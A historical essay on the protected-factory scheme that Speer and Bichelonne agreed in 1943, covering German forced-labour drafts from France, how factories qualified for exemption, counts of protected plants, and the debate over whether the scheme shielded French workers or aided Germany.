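# Protected factories under the 1943 Speer–Bichelonne agreement

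## Forced labour for Germany and the firms that lost workers to it

A protected factory (in German *Sperrbetrieb*, or S-Betrieb) was a plant in German-occupied western Europe whose workers were exempt from deportation to Germany as forced labour because the plant produced for German needs. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, and Jean Bichelonne, the French minister of industrial production, agreed on the arrangement for France in September 1943, and it then spread to Belgium and the Netherlands. Some see it as a way of protecting workers, others as a means of exploitation, and others as a bargain that mostly suited the firms. Judging between these views requires knowing what a factory could expect without protection. By the summer of 1943, French managers had a year's experience of that.

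### Who governed France

France signed an armistice with Germany in June 1940. An authoritarian French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain settled in Vichy and kept formal sovereignty over the whole country. In the north and west, however, the armistice gave Germany the "rights of the occupying power", and French officials there had to follow German military regulations. The German Military Commander in France exercised those rights from the Hôtel Majestic in Paris, where Elmar Michel, the head of his economic section, met French ministers every week. In *L’inspection du travail et la main-d’œuvre sous l’Occupation (1940–1944)*, de Taillac (2020) uses the minutes to show that much of French labour policy came out of these meetings. His study covers the labour inspectorate, the civil servants who had to apply that policy in the factories.

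The industrial departments of Nord and Pas-de-Calais answered to the German command in Brussels, and Germany in effect annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine. In November 1942 German troops occupied the south as well. The Vichy government stayed in place, headed by Pierre Laval, who had returned to power in April 1942.

### Why Germany wanted French workers

German industry ran short of men because the army kept taking them. Berger (2003) traces this shortage in the steel industry in *L'exploitation de la main d'œuvre française dans l'industrie sidérurgique allemande*. Prisoners of war filled the gaps at first, with about 300,000 working in the German economy in February 1940 and over 1.2 million a year later. But the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 turned into a long war, and by 1942 the government was asking steelmakers for more output while drafting their skilled workers. In December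 1942 Speer sent plant directors a secret circular telling them to list a fifth of their eligible staff to relieve soldiers at the front. Foreigners, most likely Frenchmen, would replace these workers. Speer mentioned Frenchmen to reassure the directors, since France could supply trained metalworkers and most of the labour arriving from eastern Europe was unskilled.

Fritz Sauckel, the Nazi governor of Thuringia, promised the replacements. Hitler had made him plenipotentiary general for labour in March 1942, with authority over all available workers, including foreigners and prisoners of war. Sauckel's office set each occupied country a quota of workers and a deadline, moved the workers to Germany and distributed them among employers. In May 1942 he authorised the use of force. According to Spoerer's *Zwangsarbeit unter dem Hakenkreuz* (2001), foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration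 camp inmates made up about 26 per cent of all workers and employees in the Reich by July 1944.

### From volunteers to conscripts

Until the spring of 1942, Germany relied mainly on volunteers for labour from France, though people were under some pressure to volunteer. German recruiting offices opened from August 1940, when around a million French people were out of work. The occupiers held down wages in France to make German wages look better, and in some towns unemployed men who refused a German job lost their benefit. Vichy's official position was "neutrality", which meant that its offices would display the posters and call in the unemployed, while German officials would do the hiring. About 185,000 people had signed up by May 1942. Relative to its workforce, France supplied far fewer volunteers than Belgium or the Netherlands.

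That month Sauckel demanded 150,000 skilled workers and 100,000 labourers. Laval answered with the *relève* ("relief"), announced on 22 June 1942, under which one French prisoner of war would come home for every three skilled workers who went to Germany. Germany still held well over a million French prisoners, many with families, so the appeal was strong. But it failed, and only 17,000 skilled workers came forward between June and the start of September. Compulsion soon followed, and by Spoerer's figures the relève brought home some 90,000 prisoners in total, in exchange for about 240,000 workers.

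On 22 August Sauckel ordered forced recruitment across the occupied countries. Laval preferred a French law to a German decree, and French and German officials drafted the law together at the Majestic on 2 September. Under the law of 4 September 1942 the government could assign men aged 18 to 50, and unmarried women aged 21 to 35, to any work it judged useful to the nation. In practice the draft fell on factory workers. Firms had to send the labour inspectorate lists of their staff, and each then received a quota of workers to give up. After mid-October officials raised the quotas by a quarter to allow for men who were unfit or failed to appear. If a worker refused to sign the contract, the inspector could sign it for him. Nearly 200,000 people left between late September and the end of December.

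Drafting only factory workers badly disrupted production and seemed unfair, and it could not supply the next quota. So on 16 February 1943 Vichy created the *Service du travail obligatoire* (STO), a compulsory labour service that called up men by age, whatever their occupation. Men born from 1920 to 1922 owed two years' service. The September law stayed in force, so a firm could now lose its young men to the STO and its older ones to the quota. According to Berger, almost half of the workers deported to Germany had gone under the September law before the STO existed.

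Sauckel's demands came in four drives, known as the Sauckel actions, of which three had begun before September 1943. De Taillac gives these figures:

| Sauckel action | Period | Workers demanded | Workers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | June to December 1942 | 250,000 | 239,750 |
| Second | January to March 1943 | 250,000 | about 250,000 |
| Third | April to December 1943 | 220,000 | 169,000 |

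Spoerer calls the third action a complete failure, although it met 77 per cent of its target. The verdict makes more sense if one also counts the further 500,000 workers Sauckel demanded in August 1943 and never got. Historians disagree about why departures fell, but France had clearly been the most compliant country in occupied Europe until then. Raphaël Spina's thesis, *La France et les Français devant le service du travail obligatoire (1942-1945)*, describes it as the only one to deliver every man demanded, at least up to the summer of 1943.

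Spina estimates that Vichy's laws forced 600,000 to 650,000 people to leave. The three actions in the table add up to slightly more because they include some 40,000 people who left before late September 1942, when compulsion had barely started. Larger totals include other groups. Spoerer's total of 1.05 million French civilian workers in Germany also includes the early volunteers and 222,000 prisoners of war whom the Germans reclassified as civilians without sending them home.

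French courts have refused these workers the legal title of deportee because they worked in ordinary firms and were not concentration camp prisoners. Since 2008 the official term has been "victims of forced labour". Berger and other historians still call them deported workers, which fairly describes how most of those on the trains after September 1942 left.

### What the draft did to a factory

Forced departures for Germany usually began with a list of names. In October 1942 the aircraft-engine maker Gnome et Rhône posted about fifty notices in its Paris workshops naming 445 men who were to leave. A labour inspector and a German delegate had chosen them together. They were skilled workers, either single or married without children. De Taillac traces what happened to 410 of them. Doctors found 111 unfit, 204 signed a contract and 95 refused. About 40 of those who refused stopped coming to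 work. German police then came to check the staff, while the management summoned the missing men by telegram.

At the company's Gennevilliers plant that December, all 51 of the men selected had disappeared before the Germans arrived. The police and soldiers took 46 others, regardless of age or family, and held 17 more as hostages until the original men appeared. Workers who fled therefore endangered those who stayed. Elsewhere, the burden shifted to other workers more quietly. When an inspector got one man off a list, the next man on it took his place and often came to complain.

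The case of Renault, the car and lorry maker, shows how a German competitor could use the system. Daimler-Benz supervised Renault's main works at Billancourt for the German authorities, and from April 1941 it tried to attract skilled men from there to its own plants. It got 446 volunteers, less than a tenth of the number it wanted. Louis Renault worked with the Germans up to a point but would not push his employees to go. Spoerer reports that Daimler-Benz then conscripted another 3,709 Renault workers with the help of the German armaments command. Fernand Picard, then head of research at Renault, described the scene in September 1942. Men went in one at a time to face a German officer and two French inspectors, who asked them to sign that they were leaving voluntarily.

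A list of names sometimes stopped a plant altogether. In October 1942 one set off a strike at the railway workshops in Oullins, near Lyon, which spread to some 12,000 workers in the area, and the minister of transport had to go there himself. About 10,000 metalworkers struck around Nantes. German soldiers occupied the factory at the centre of the dispute and arrested men on the list, and the inspector signed their contracts for them. Afterwards officials stopped posting names and sent letters instead, which gave people time to disappear. At a factory in Belfort, early in 1943, the Germans came for 50 workers and had rounded up 32 when panic broke out and the entire workforce ran. In Savoie inspectors deliberately gave eight to ten days' notice. Of the 2,601 people selected there, 406 left, 670 were unfit and 785 did not turn up. The French called such draft evaders *réfractaires*.

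Employers lost the skilled men, who were deliberately chosen for the list, and also workers who left in case they were next. Replacing any of them was hard because in metalworking and related trades nobody could hire, dismiss or resign without an inspector's permission. Employers also supplied the staff lists for the selection, and in some places German officers ordered them to name the men on their own responsibility. In January 1943 Vichy told its officials to prevent this and leave the choice to the inspector.

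### German orders and the privileges that came with them

Many of the firms that lost workers to Germany were already working for Germany. Spoerer estimates that by the spring of 1942, 400,000 people in France were employed in armaments plants on German business, and another 445,000 worked for the German forces and the Organisation Todt, the German construction body that built the Atlantic Wall coastal fortifications. Some orders came through contracts that German authorities and companies signed directly with French firms. Others came from German manufacturers that moved part of their own production to plants in the occupied countries, a practice called *Auftragsverlagerung*, or transferred orders. France financed much of this work through the occupation costs it owed Germany and through clearing accounts, in which the French side paid its exporters and Germany ran up a debt.

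Firms needed coal and steel to fulfil their contracts, and Vichy had its own system for allocating materials. From August 1940 it set up organisation committees, one for each branch of industry and run largely by industrialists, to direct production. A central office under the Ministry of Industrial Production allocated materials. The Germans supervised the allocation in every branch and made sure that firms working for them came first. They also wanted to use the committees for recruitment. In 1941 they complained that employers were obstructing departures for Germany and asked Vichy to instruct firms and committees to help, but Vichy refused. A year later the ministry was working with the committees to form whole teams of workers from large French companies, which would go to the German firms those companies already dealt with. French officials liked the scheme because the men would keep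 a tie to their employer.

Producing for Germany benefited a plant well before September 1943. In the autumn of 1941 the occupiers recognised some 700 armaments plants (*R-Betriebe*) and 3,500 priority plants (*V-Betriebe*). According to De Taillac, these could count on steady orders, allocations of energy and raw materials, and help in finding workers. In Nantes in 1941, for example, the German command wanted to move the employees of Sudry, which made tools for canneries, to a nearby munitions factory. The inspector said he had no legal power to do it, so the Germans moved them anyway. Other firms lost their raw materials and had to shut, about 3,700 of them entirely and 1,350 in part, which released their workers for German use.

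De Taillac does not list immunity from the labour draft among the advantages, and he notes that the levies of 1942 and 1943 disrupted even firms making German weapons. Gnome et Rhône is the obvious example. Exemptions were patchy and went mostly to individuals. A doctor could declare a man unfit, and some inspectors spared fathers of large families or former prisoners of war. Jean Cassou, an inspector in the south-west, recalled arguing before an appeal board that a man was indispensable to his armaments plant, and issuing papers that classed people as underground miners, who were exempt. A manager could plead for a particular toolmaker in this way, but he had no dependable way to keep his workforce.

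### Speer, Sauckel and Bichelonne

Several German bodies competed for the same French workers. De Taillac names three for 1942: the German Labour Front, the Nazi labour organisation, which wanted them in Germany; the army's armaments service, which wanted them at their machines in France to complete its orders; and the Organisation Todt, which wanted them on the coast. The Organisation Todt had 200,000 people on its French sites by the spring of 1943. Sauckel's job required him to send workers to Germany. He had promised German employers replacements, and a man who stayed in Lyon or Billancourt did not count towards his figures, even if he made parts for German aircraft.

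Speer was responsible for weapons output, wherever the weapons were made. A skilled man working in France was already producing, and sending him to Germany meant a lost order in France and, quite possibly, an unwilling worker in Germany. Speer therefore wanted the occupied countries to produce more at home. The division between Speer and Sauckel was not clear-cut, though. Speer's circular of December 1942 had counted on French replacements for German steelworkers, and an armaments command helped Daimler-Benz strip Renault of workers.

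Bichelonne had been in charge of French industrial production since April 1942, and both Laval and the Germans trusted him. He wanted French industry to have a place in a German-led European economy, but the labour draft was taking workers from the factories this plan depended on. He also helped run the draft. He signed the instructions that put the September 1942 law into effect, and the separate STO administration that Vichy created in February 1943 came under his ministry.

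By June 1943 departures for Germany had dropped sharply, and Michel was telling the French at the Majestic that their new administration did not work and that they needed harsher policing. Laval gave regional prefects full powers. But when Sauckel came back for more workers on 6 August, Laval refused him. The following month, Bichelonne negotiated with Speer in Berlin.

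## What Speer and Bichelonne agreed in September 1943

The Berlin talks began with a French offer. In July 1943, as the third Sauckel action brought in fewer and fewer men, Bichelonne wrote to three German officials in Paris, proposing that French engineering and aircraft factories do more work for the "European war economy". Michel received the letter on 15 July, Erich Stud (Speer's representative in France) on 20 July, and Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel (the Military Commander) on 26 July. Bichelonne presented the idea as French help against Bolshevism and asked to explain it to Speer in person. Vouzelle (2017), in *La concentration industrielle dans la France de Vichy*, traces the offer through the French ministry's files and thinks Bichelonne also hoped to limit how many workers left for Germany. On 9 September Speer invited him to Berlin.

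In his memoirs, however, Speer says that he first suggested protecting French factories from Sauckel, also in July. Both accounts could be true, since Bichelonne's letters offered production and Speer may have been the first to mention protection. But the French pressed the matter three times in eleven days, so they hardly needed persuading.

### The plan to move consumer goods to France

Speer had more to bargain with by the time he met Bichelonne. According to Time magazine, he took charge of all German production on 2 September, having previously handled only munitions. That gave him control of the factories making shoes, clothing and furniture.

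Speer explained the plan in 1946 at the Nuremberg trial of the leading Nazis, in testimony that Harvard Law School has published. A large part of German industry was still making consumer goods for civilians and the armed forces. Similar factories in the occupied west were idle because they had no raw materials. Speer proposed sending them materials that Germany could make, such as synthetic wool, so that they could produce the goods instead. About a million people would then have work in their own countries, and he could move a million Germans into arms production.

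Converting German civilian factories to armaments was worth more to Speer than bringing a million French workers to Germany would have been. When a German shoe factory switched to armaments, he gained its building, managers and electricity supply as well as its workers. Such factories had always had low priority and had received no foreign workers, so their staff were almost all German, and Speer valued Germans more highly in arms production than any foreigners. The disadvantage would come after the war, when the converted factories would need six to eight months to return to their old business. Speer told a meeting of Nazi regional leaders in Posen that Germany would have to make the greater sacrifice.

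Speer also told the court that he had not meant to increase arms production in France, where earlier attempts had failed. This claim suited his defence, and it doesn't quite fit what his officials asked for in Berlin. Their list included optical equipment, gears, springs, valves and radio parts, and Speer himself asked for military equipment as well as civilian goods.

### Three meetings on 17 September

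Bichelonne attended three meetings on the same day, and Vouzelle summarises the French minutes of all of them. The first was in Speer's office. Speer had with him Stud, Michel, the textile specialist Walther Schieber and Hans Kehrl, another of his senior officials. Bichelonne brought three members of his ministry, including Charbonneaux, who handled its economic relations with the Germans.

Speer asked twice for guarantees that French firms would carry out their orders properly. After some discussion he agreed to protect from labour levies every branch of industry that took part in production programmes for Germany. Bichelonne also secured a role for his ministry in advising the Germans on which French suppliers to use, since the Germans did not know the firms well enough to choose.

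Later that morning, in Schieber's office, the two sides discussed how much of a factory's output would have to go to Germany for its workers to qualify. Schieber suggested 80 or 90 per cent and Bichelonne 75. The afternoon meeting, at Wannsee on the edge of Berlin, dealt mainly with energy and with German proposals to close smaller plants. The two sides also agreed that German orders could go to firms in either zone of France, whereas earlier German schemes for favoured factories had covered only the north and west. Bichelonne told the Germans that once protection was in place, the labour problem would disappear.

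A French summary written three days later describes the atmosphere as friendly, with one large misunderstanding. The Germans saw themselves as commanding Europe and defending it in the east, and they considered moving workers or machines to Germany as natural as any wartime requisition. They could not understand why the French so fiercely opposed working in Germany.

### What Speer put in writing

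Bichelonne had no authority to discuss labour. According to Speer's testimony, he said at their final conference that Laval had expressly forbidden it. He then pointed out that the new programme would be impossible if recruitment for Germany continued at the same rate, and Speer agreed. In his memoirs, Speer writes that they made this bargain in a private conversation and confirmed it with a handshake at the general meeting. He was proud of the bargain, which they had made on their own initiative, with Bichelonne ignoring Laval and Speer disowning Sauckel.

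The minutes make the episode look less daring. Protection from the labour draft came up in the first meeting, in front of officials from both sides, and Schieber was negotiating the percentage before lunch. There may also have been a private conversation, but labour was discussed openly. Speer acted alone only briefly, since about ten days later he had to report to Hitler, who was satisfied.

The accounts also differ on how much Speer conceded. At Nuremberg he said that he and Bichelonne had agreed to protect all French production, from raw materials to finished goods. In the minutes he agreed to protect the branches taking part in programmes for Germany. The letter that put the scheme into effect, dated 8 October 1943 and signed by Speer, was narrower still because it set conditions for each factory. Vouzelle refers in one place to an agreement "signed with Speer", but the letter is the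 text that officials had to apply.

Speer's promise to keep the scheme going was only verbal. He testified that he gave Bichelonne his word to stand by it for a long time, and that both knew it would make recruitment for Germany almost impossible. He had a motive to say this, because the prosecution had charged him with sharing responsibility for deporting foreign workers. Sauckel had no such motive, and he gave a similar account to the Central Planning Board, the Speer-led German body that allocated raw materials and discussed labour needs. His staff in France had told him that recruitment was finished because officials in every prefecture were saying that nobody had to go to Germany any more. Whatever the letter said, the broad version was evidently circulating in France, and Sauckel was soon trying to undo it.

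### How a factory qualified

Under the letter of 8 October, a plant could obtain protected status if at least 70 per cent of its output went to Germany, directly or indirectly. This threshold was lower than Bichelonne had asked for. Because indirect deliveries counted, firms that supplied other firms could also qualify. The eligible branches were raw materials, steel, building and public works, semi-finished and finished goods, and crafts. The rules applied throughout the occupied west.

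French officials stretched the definition further. In November the ministry reminded the organisation committees that a plant could also qualify if its output mattered to the French economy. In a speech to the presidents of the chambers of commerce on 9 November, Bichelonne described a test much looser than the 70 per cent threshold. He said France and Germany no longer had separate programmes but a single one, part of which went to Germany. Once a branch had a programme, every factory taking part in it would be protected, even if it produced for French needs or for export.

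The ministry in Paris proposed factories, often from lists that the organisation committees had drawn up, and the Germans decided. By February 1944 the standard route was for a firm to apply to its organisation committee, which passed the request to the responsible government commissioner. The commissioner chose whether to send it on to the Germans. If they approved, the firm received a German certificate, issued by the Military Commander in the north and by Speer's armaments staff in the south, and a letter from the French ministry, sent by recorded delivery.

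In the north, the local military commands handed out the German certificates and tended to hold their own inquiries. Some withheld certificates because a firm was small or had no German orders. The command in Angers turned down a cap maker on the grounds that its products were unimportant. Charbonneaux complained about such inquiries in March 1944. Walter Jehle, who dealt with the scheme for the Military Commander, replied that the lists from Paris contained wrong addresses and factories that had already closed. He added that the commands had objected to fewer than 100 of about 6,000 firms. By that measure, the broad French reading mostly prevailed.

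In return for protection, a factory had to complete its programme on time and to a faultless standard, and the ministry told managers to raise output so that they could take more orders. A protected factory could also recruit, which gave workers a reason to move there. From February 1944 it was exempt from the weekly closing day that Vichy had imposed to save electricity.

France already had its own scheme. In March 1943 Bichelonne's ministry had begun issuing "priority factory" certificates to firms that met essential French needs, and about 8,000 received one, many of them tiny. In one Burgundian department, Côte-d'Or, 453 of the 785 eligible craft businesses were farriers' forges. The certificates were meant to exempt staff from requisition, but the Germans never recognised them. A ministry note of May 1943 admitted that they gave less protection than the V-Betrieb status Germany granted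 to its own suppliers. The writer believed that this status did keep workers off the lists, but De Taillac's evidence that the draft disrupted even firms making German weapons suggests that he was too hopeful. In the autumn, both governments recognised the same certificate for the first time.

### What it meant for a worker

Protected status belonged to the factory, and a worker had it only while he was employed there. The management held the certificate and had to put up a notice that the staff were working under an approved plan. Some French officials disliked this because the Resistance could use the notices to choose which factories to sabotage. Individual papers were for trades not based in factories. Collectors of scrap metal and rabbit skins, for instance, carried a green card that proved both identity and exemption, but it covered only the head of the business.

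Companies tried to use one certificate to cover several plants. The Valentine varnish company received one in October 1943 for its main works at Gennevilliers, near Paris. Its factory at Villeurbanne, near Lyon, was still relying on a copy the following January, although the Germans had ruled in November that a certificate covered only the plant named on it and that only the original was valid. Head offices and sales departments had no protection. Young men in a protected factory had to work in production, so a manager could not protect them by giving them office jobs.

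The most generous rule concerned men who had already been called up. According to Speer, any Frenchman with a summons for Germany could enter a protected factory instead, and the labour authorities could not then remove him. Bichelonne similarly told the chambers of commerce that the authorities would automatically regularise the status of draft evaders who came back and took a job.

On 25 November 1943 French and German officials agreed in principle to create a second class of protected factory, S-2, in which protection covered only workers hired before 1 January 1944. In the first class, S-1, it covered all workers, whenever they had joined. A man who received his summons in the spring of 1944 therefore had to find an S-1 factory to be protected, and he might have had trouble learning which ones they were. The ministry's textile officials in Dijon heard about the two classes in early December,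 but at the end of February its engineering officials were still telling a manufacturer that they knew nothing about them. Around the same time, several German commands barred protected factories from hiring anyone without permission, until Charbonneaux persuaded Jehle to lift the ban.

Protected workers could also still be moved within France. In December 1943 a tinware factory in Beaune, which had a German order for 100,000 storm lanterns, tried to keep its only fitter. The factory had held protected status for a month and also had two older classifications, but the French labour office sent the fitter to the state arsenal at Roanne.

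### The letter S

Speer's letter referred only to "S enterprises", and people have expanded the initial in three ways. *Sperrbetrieb* means a blocked plant, one closed to Sauckel's recruiters, and *Schutzbetrieb* means a protected plant. Vouzelle gives both and cites earlier French historians who accepted either but rejected the third, *Speer-Betrieb*, named after the minister.

The third reading is an easy mistake because Speer and *Sperr* sound alike. It appears in the English transcript at Harvard Law School, where Speer's lawyer introduces the subject as "the Speer industries, or the S industries". He may have said *Sperr* and been misheard by an interpreter. The best reason to prefer *Sperrbetriebe* is that Speer himself used it in the same testimony.

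### How many factories had protected status

The certificate for Valentine's Gennevilliers works, dated 20 October 1943, only twelve days after Speer's letter, was already number 621. After that, the numbers depended on bargaining, as in the textile industry. Its organisation committee first listed 2,000 factories, then cut the list to 646 because the German textile office thought about 300 would be enough for French needs. The Germans then offered 950 places, 410 of them for French needs, but three days later they reduced the total to 764 and demanded the names that same evening. The French handed over 764 names in November and kept negotiating. By August 1944 more than 2,000 textile factories were protected, about as many as the committee had first wanted.

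For France as a whole, Vouzelle gives these figures:

| Date | Scope | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 1944 | Certificates that local German commands had dealt with | about 6,000 |
| 29 March 1944 | Protected factories, by Jehle's estimate | nearly 15,000 |
| 1 August 1944 | Protected factories, by the count of the French office that sent out the letters | 15,382 |

The number can't really have more than doubled in three weeks in March. Approvals ran well ahead of the paperwork, and one foundry firm with protected status from 1 January was still waiting for its certificate two months later. The August total is uncertain by a few hundred. The ministry's departments counted 15,602 factories, while a breakdown by branch adds up to 15,199, of which 8,707 were S-1 and 6,492 were S-2. A man who arrived in 1944 gained no protection in the S-2 factories, which made up more than two-fifths of the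 total. Mechanical and electrical engineering accounted for about half the total.

The growth came largely from the French side. By 8 February 1944, German officials had selected 2,880 engineering firms, mostly large or medium-sized ones working for Germany. Bichelonne's ministry had proposed 7,872, many of them small firms it considered useful to France.

Vouzelle counts factories rather than workers, so his figures cannot show whether Speer got his million workers. Coverage was wide but uneven. In the Dijon region, 917 of 2,711 establishments (34 per cent) had protected status in July 1944. These were the largest employers, so the share of workers covered must have been higher. Among engineering plants, 42 per cent were protected around Nantes and 65 per cent around Dijon. Around Marseille, every engineering plant with more than 50 workers was supposed to have protected status.

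### Plants marked for closure

Factories without protection risked closure as well as losing workers to the labour draft. A Vichy law of December 1941 concentrated production by closing some plants and giving their work, materials and often their staff to others. It led to more than 15,000 closure orders. German contracts were among the best defences against closure. When a wire-drawing company in Montbéliard received a closure order for November 1942, it asked its customers to protest and appealed to the German armaments inspectorate. It lost its aluminium-sheet business but kept the rest.

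In Berlin the Germans wanted to go further. Kehrl argued that they could supervise their orders more easily if a few large firms carried them out. Bichelonne accepted this for mines and semi-finished products. For finished goods he defended small workshops, whose owners had a personal interest in wasting nothing, and said that technically poor plants should be closed, whatever their size. The meeting ended without a new closure plan.

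French officials treated that as a victory. On 4 October, before Speer had signed his letter, the head of the ministry's engineering department told his staff to argue that the agreement ruled out almost all further closures. This was a negotiating position, and Vouzelle reports no such promise from the Germans. Even so, by December the Germans had suspended closures in the leather trades, and French officials were discussing whether some plants could reopen. In the fur trade, workshops in France were to process the 15 million rabbit skins that Germany was demanding for 1944.

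Three days before the Berlin talks, Bichelonne wrote to Michel that giving priority to too many firms made that priority worthless, and offered to shorten the existing lists substantially. Instead he helped to create a much longer one. In March 1944, when Charbonneaux asked for the porcelain factories of Limoges to be included, Jehle warned him that further additions could endanger the whole scheme. By May there was not enough coal, electricity or raw material to supply every protected factory. An official of the Military Commander proposed sorting them into three groups and keeping only the first running under all circumstances. Factories in the other two groups might keep their workers but lack the electricity to run their machines.

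## The case that protected factories shielded French workers

Even without electricity, a protected factory could keep its workers out of Germany, and the scheme's defenders cared more about this than about anything the factory made. Laval and Bichelonne held that a Frenchman was better off working for the Germans in France than in Germany. Employers said after the war that they had kept their staff together. Speer told the Nuremberg tribunal that the scheme had almost ended recruitment in the West for work in Germany. They were all defending their own conduct, but workers who had nothing to excuse also took protected jobs to stay out of Germany.

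### Ministers and employers

Bichelonne died in Germany in December 1944 and never had to defend the agreement in court. Laval wrote his defence in prison in 1945, before France executed him for treason. It was published in English in 1948 as *The Unpublished Diary of Pierre Laval*. The appendices include Sauckel's report to Hitler of 9 August 1943, written three days after Laval had refused him more workers. That refusal was probably Laval's best evidence. At least one German official also thought it had mattered. According to minutes from 1944, he said that very few Frenchmen had arrived since Laval declared, late the previous summer, that he would send no more. The minutes appear in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, an American court that tried German officials after the main trial.

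Laval's earlier conduct makes him a poor witness. Spina (2019), in *La Résistance face au Service du Travail Obligatoire*, notes that in May 1942 Laval wrote to the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, offering French labour on his own initiative. By the summer of 1943 his government had met 92 per cent of Sauckel's demands, the highest rate in occupied Europe. Laval could plausibly claim only that he began shielding workers in August 1943, but that is enough for the defence of protected factories.

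Employers argued that German orders kept their firms open and their staff together, and that the wages they paid also supported local families and shops. This claim is weak for 1942, when the draft took skilled men even from Gnome et Rhône. It is much stronger from October 1943, when a certificate covered a firm's whole workforce. But employers made this argument after the war, when they had to explain why they had worked for the enemy, and those who had mainly wanted the business would have said the same.

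### Refusing the draft without hiding

Many workers refused the STO through official channels, without going underground. Spina coined the word *refusance* for this in his thesis on the labour draft. Taking a protected job was one way to do it, and joining the police was another. Spina also includes false medical certificates. These were illegal, but unlike a draft evader, a man who had one could live openly under his own name.

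A man who hid lost his wage, which might leave his family with nothing, and had to manage without valid identity papers or ration tickets. In 1942 a colleague might also have to go to Germany in his place, perhaps an older man with children. Many people also felt bound to obey because the summons came from France's own government, whereas elsewhere in occupied Europe the Germans issued such orders themselves. French families thought of it as something like military service. Serge Ravanel, a Resistance leader in the south, remembered parents who were equally terrified of their son going to Germany and of the dishonour if he ignored the call. They often threw the Resistance's messengers out of the house.

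More men hid in 1943, and Spina puts the final number of evaders at nearly 250,000. About three-quarters lived on farms and a tenth stayed hidden at home. Only 40,000 to 50,000 joined the *maquis*, the Resistance bands in the forests and mountains, which lost between a quarter and a half of their strength in the winter of 1943–44. Men who had joined only to escape the STO were often the first to go home and accept Vichy's offers of amnesty. They could now take a job in a protected factory under Bichelonne's promise to returning evaders.

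A protected job let a man earn a wage, keep his ration card and live at home without disobeying anyone. The exemption covered everyone in his plant, so he had less reason to worry about his colleagues there, but it left men in unprotected workshops more likely to be taken as long as Sauckel had quotas to fill. Spina's thesis finds that people at first cared less about dodging the draft than about making sure it fell on everyone equally, and protected factories spread it unevenly.

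### What a worker escaped in Germany

French workers arriving in Germany went first to one of 46 sorting camps. Spina (2017), in *Working in the Enemy’s Country*, reports that the workers compared these camps to slave markets because employers picked men by their build. Guards beat and sometimes shot prisoners, mostly Poles and Soviets, in front of them. The job a man got often had nothing to do with his trade or the contract he had signed in France.

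At least three in four French workers in Germany then lived in housing camps. A French medical report from the summer of 1944 classed 15 to 20 per cent of the camps as unhealthy, 1 or 2 per cent as mostly clean and the rest as bearable. In Stettin, more than 1,500 men slept on two obsolete ships. There was about one doctor for every 10,000 French workers, and the doctors often accused the sick of shirking. Disease killed 13,000 to 18,000 French workers, about half of all those who died in Germany. That implies 26,000 to 36,000 deaths in total, or around 3 per cent of the 1.05 million French civilian workers in Spoerer's count.

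In Germany, an employer could also have a man locked up in a labour re-education camp for working slowly or trying to escape. Between 30,000 and 50,000 French workers spent at least three weeks in one, and about 1,000 of them died. The Germans sent up to 6,000 French workers to concentration camps and beheaded 450 after mock trials. Allied bombing was worst in northern Germany, but it also hit French factories, including Renault's, so a protected job reduced the risk of being bombed but did not remove it.

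Some of Spina's evidence weakens this case. Employers paid French workers until the last day of the war, and 250,000 families received 10 billion francs from them, an average of 40,000 francs each. German rations were better than French ones, though a minority of workers were badly fed and lost up to a quarter of their weight. In a 1943 survey, 35 per cent felt that their new job was beneath them, which suggests that the others could put up with theirs. When a historian questioned 76 former forced workers in 1987, 32 described the German population as indifferent, 20 as suspicious, 13 as aggressive and 11 as discreetly helpful.

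For most men, Germany meant separation, dirt and boredom, with a small chance of death. They wanted to get away, and more than 100,000 went home on leave and never returned. The men whom protected factories might have kept in France would have fared worse than average, because they would have arrived late. Workers in Lyon or Billancourt were free by September 1944, while those who had left for Germany the previous winter had to stay until the spring of 1945, working longer hours on less food as citizens of what was now an enemy country. The Germans arrested more French workers after the liberation of Paris than in all the years before it.

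### The premises of the argument

Put together, the case for protected factories as a shield looks like this:

1. Without a protected job, the worker would have gone to Germany.
2. Germany would have been much worse for him than France.
3. His work in France added little to the German war effort.
4. Giving the occupier a little help is justified if it spares a worker serious harm.

Everything here except the last line is a question of fact. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it would still work even if Speer had cared only about output and employers only about orders.

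The evidence on conditions in Germany supports the argument fairly well, but it is harder to say whether a given worker would otherwise have gone there. Early in 1943, a man who received a summons had good reason to think he would. By the autumn, when the scheme began, departures had already dropped and other ways of avoiding the draft were improving. Police and gendarmes had largely stopped hunting evaders, and the Resistance was mass-producing false papers. Jean Isméolari, a labour inspector in Paris, got 30,000 people out of the draft through semi-official review commissions. But a toolmaker in October 1943 could not know that departures would stay low. He knew what had happened to the men on the previous year's lists, and Sauckel was still asking for more workers.

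The claim that work in France did little for Germany is the weakest part of this case. Speer testified that about 400,000 workers had come from France in 1943, while the number of people in France working for Germany had fallen by 450,000. By his reckoning, the draft was losing Germany more labour than it gained, and he wanted protected factories to stop the loss. His plan also relied on French production of consumer goods to free German factories for armaments. The BBC's French service repeatedly told listeners that going to Germany released Germans for the army and delayed the liberation of France, but staying in a protected factory might also release Germans for work in the arms industry.

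Defenders can make the more modest and more plausible claim that a worker helped Germany no more in France than he would have in Germany. The German economic chamber rated the French as the most productive foreign workers, at 90 per cent of the German level, and their arrival in Germany also freed German men for the front. If the two kinds of work were worth about the same to Germany, the worker's own safety could reasonably decide between them. But this assumes that he had to work for Germany somewhere. If he could have hidden on a farm, taking a protected job gave Germany more help, and other people would suffer if that help prolonged the war.

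### Speer's defence and the tribunal's answer

At Nuremberg, Speer's lawyer, Hans Flächsner, wanted to answer the deportation charge by citing protected factories as evidence that Speer had changed his policy in 1943. On 20 June 1946 Speer testified that he had completely endorsed Sauckel's measures in the West until that spring, because until then "no obvious disadvantages had resulted for me". After that, more and more of the men Sauckel called up failed to appear. Large-scale violence only drove them into the forests, where they joined the Resistance, and production suffered.

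Speer also said that he had kept his word to Bichelonne against Hitler's wishes. On 4 January 1944 Hitler confirmed the protected factories but also ordered Sauckel to find 3.5 million more workers in the occupied territories, which Speer called a useless compromise. Speer then sent the Military Commander in France his own version of the decision. The commander would have two interpretations once the official order arrived, and Speer expected him to prefer the one that left the factories alone.

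The presiding judge, Sir Geoffrey Lawrence, said impatiently that the tribunal cared only whether Speer's plans were legal, not whether they were efficient. He said of the workers kept in France, "If they were forced to work there, it is just as illegal" as forcing them to work in Germany. He added that this was at least what the prosecution was suggesting, so he was putting its point to the defence rather than ruling on it.

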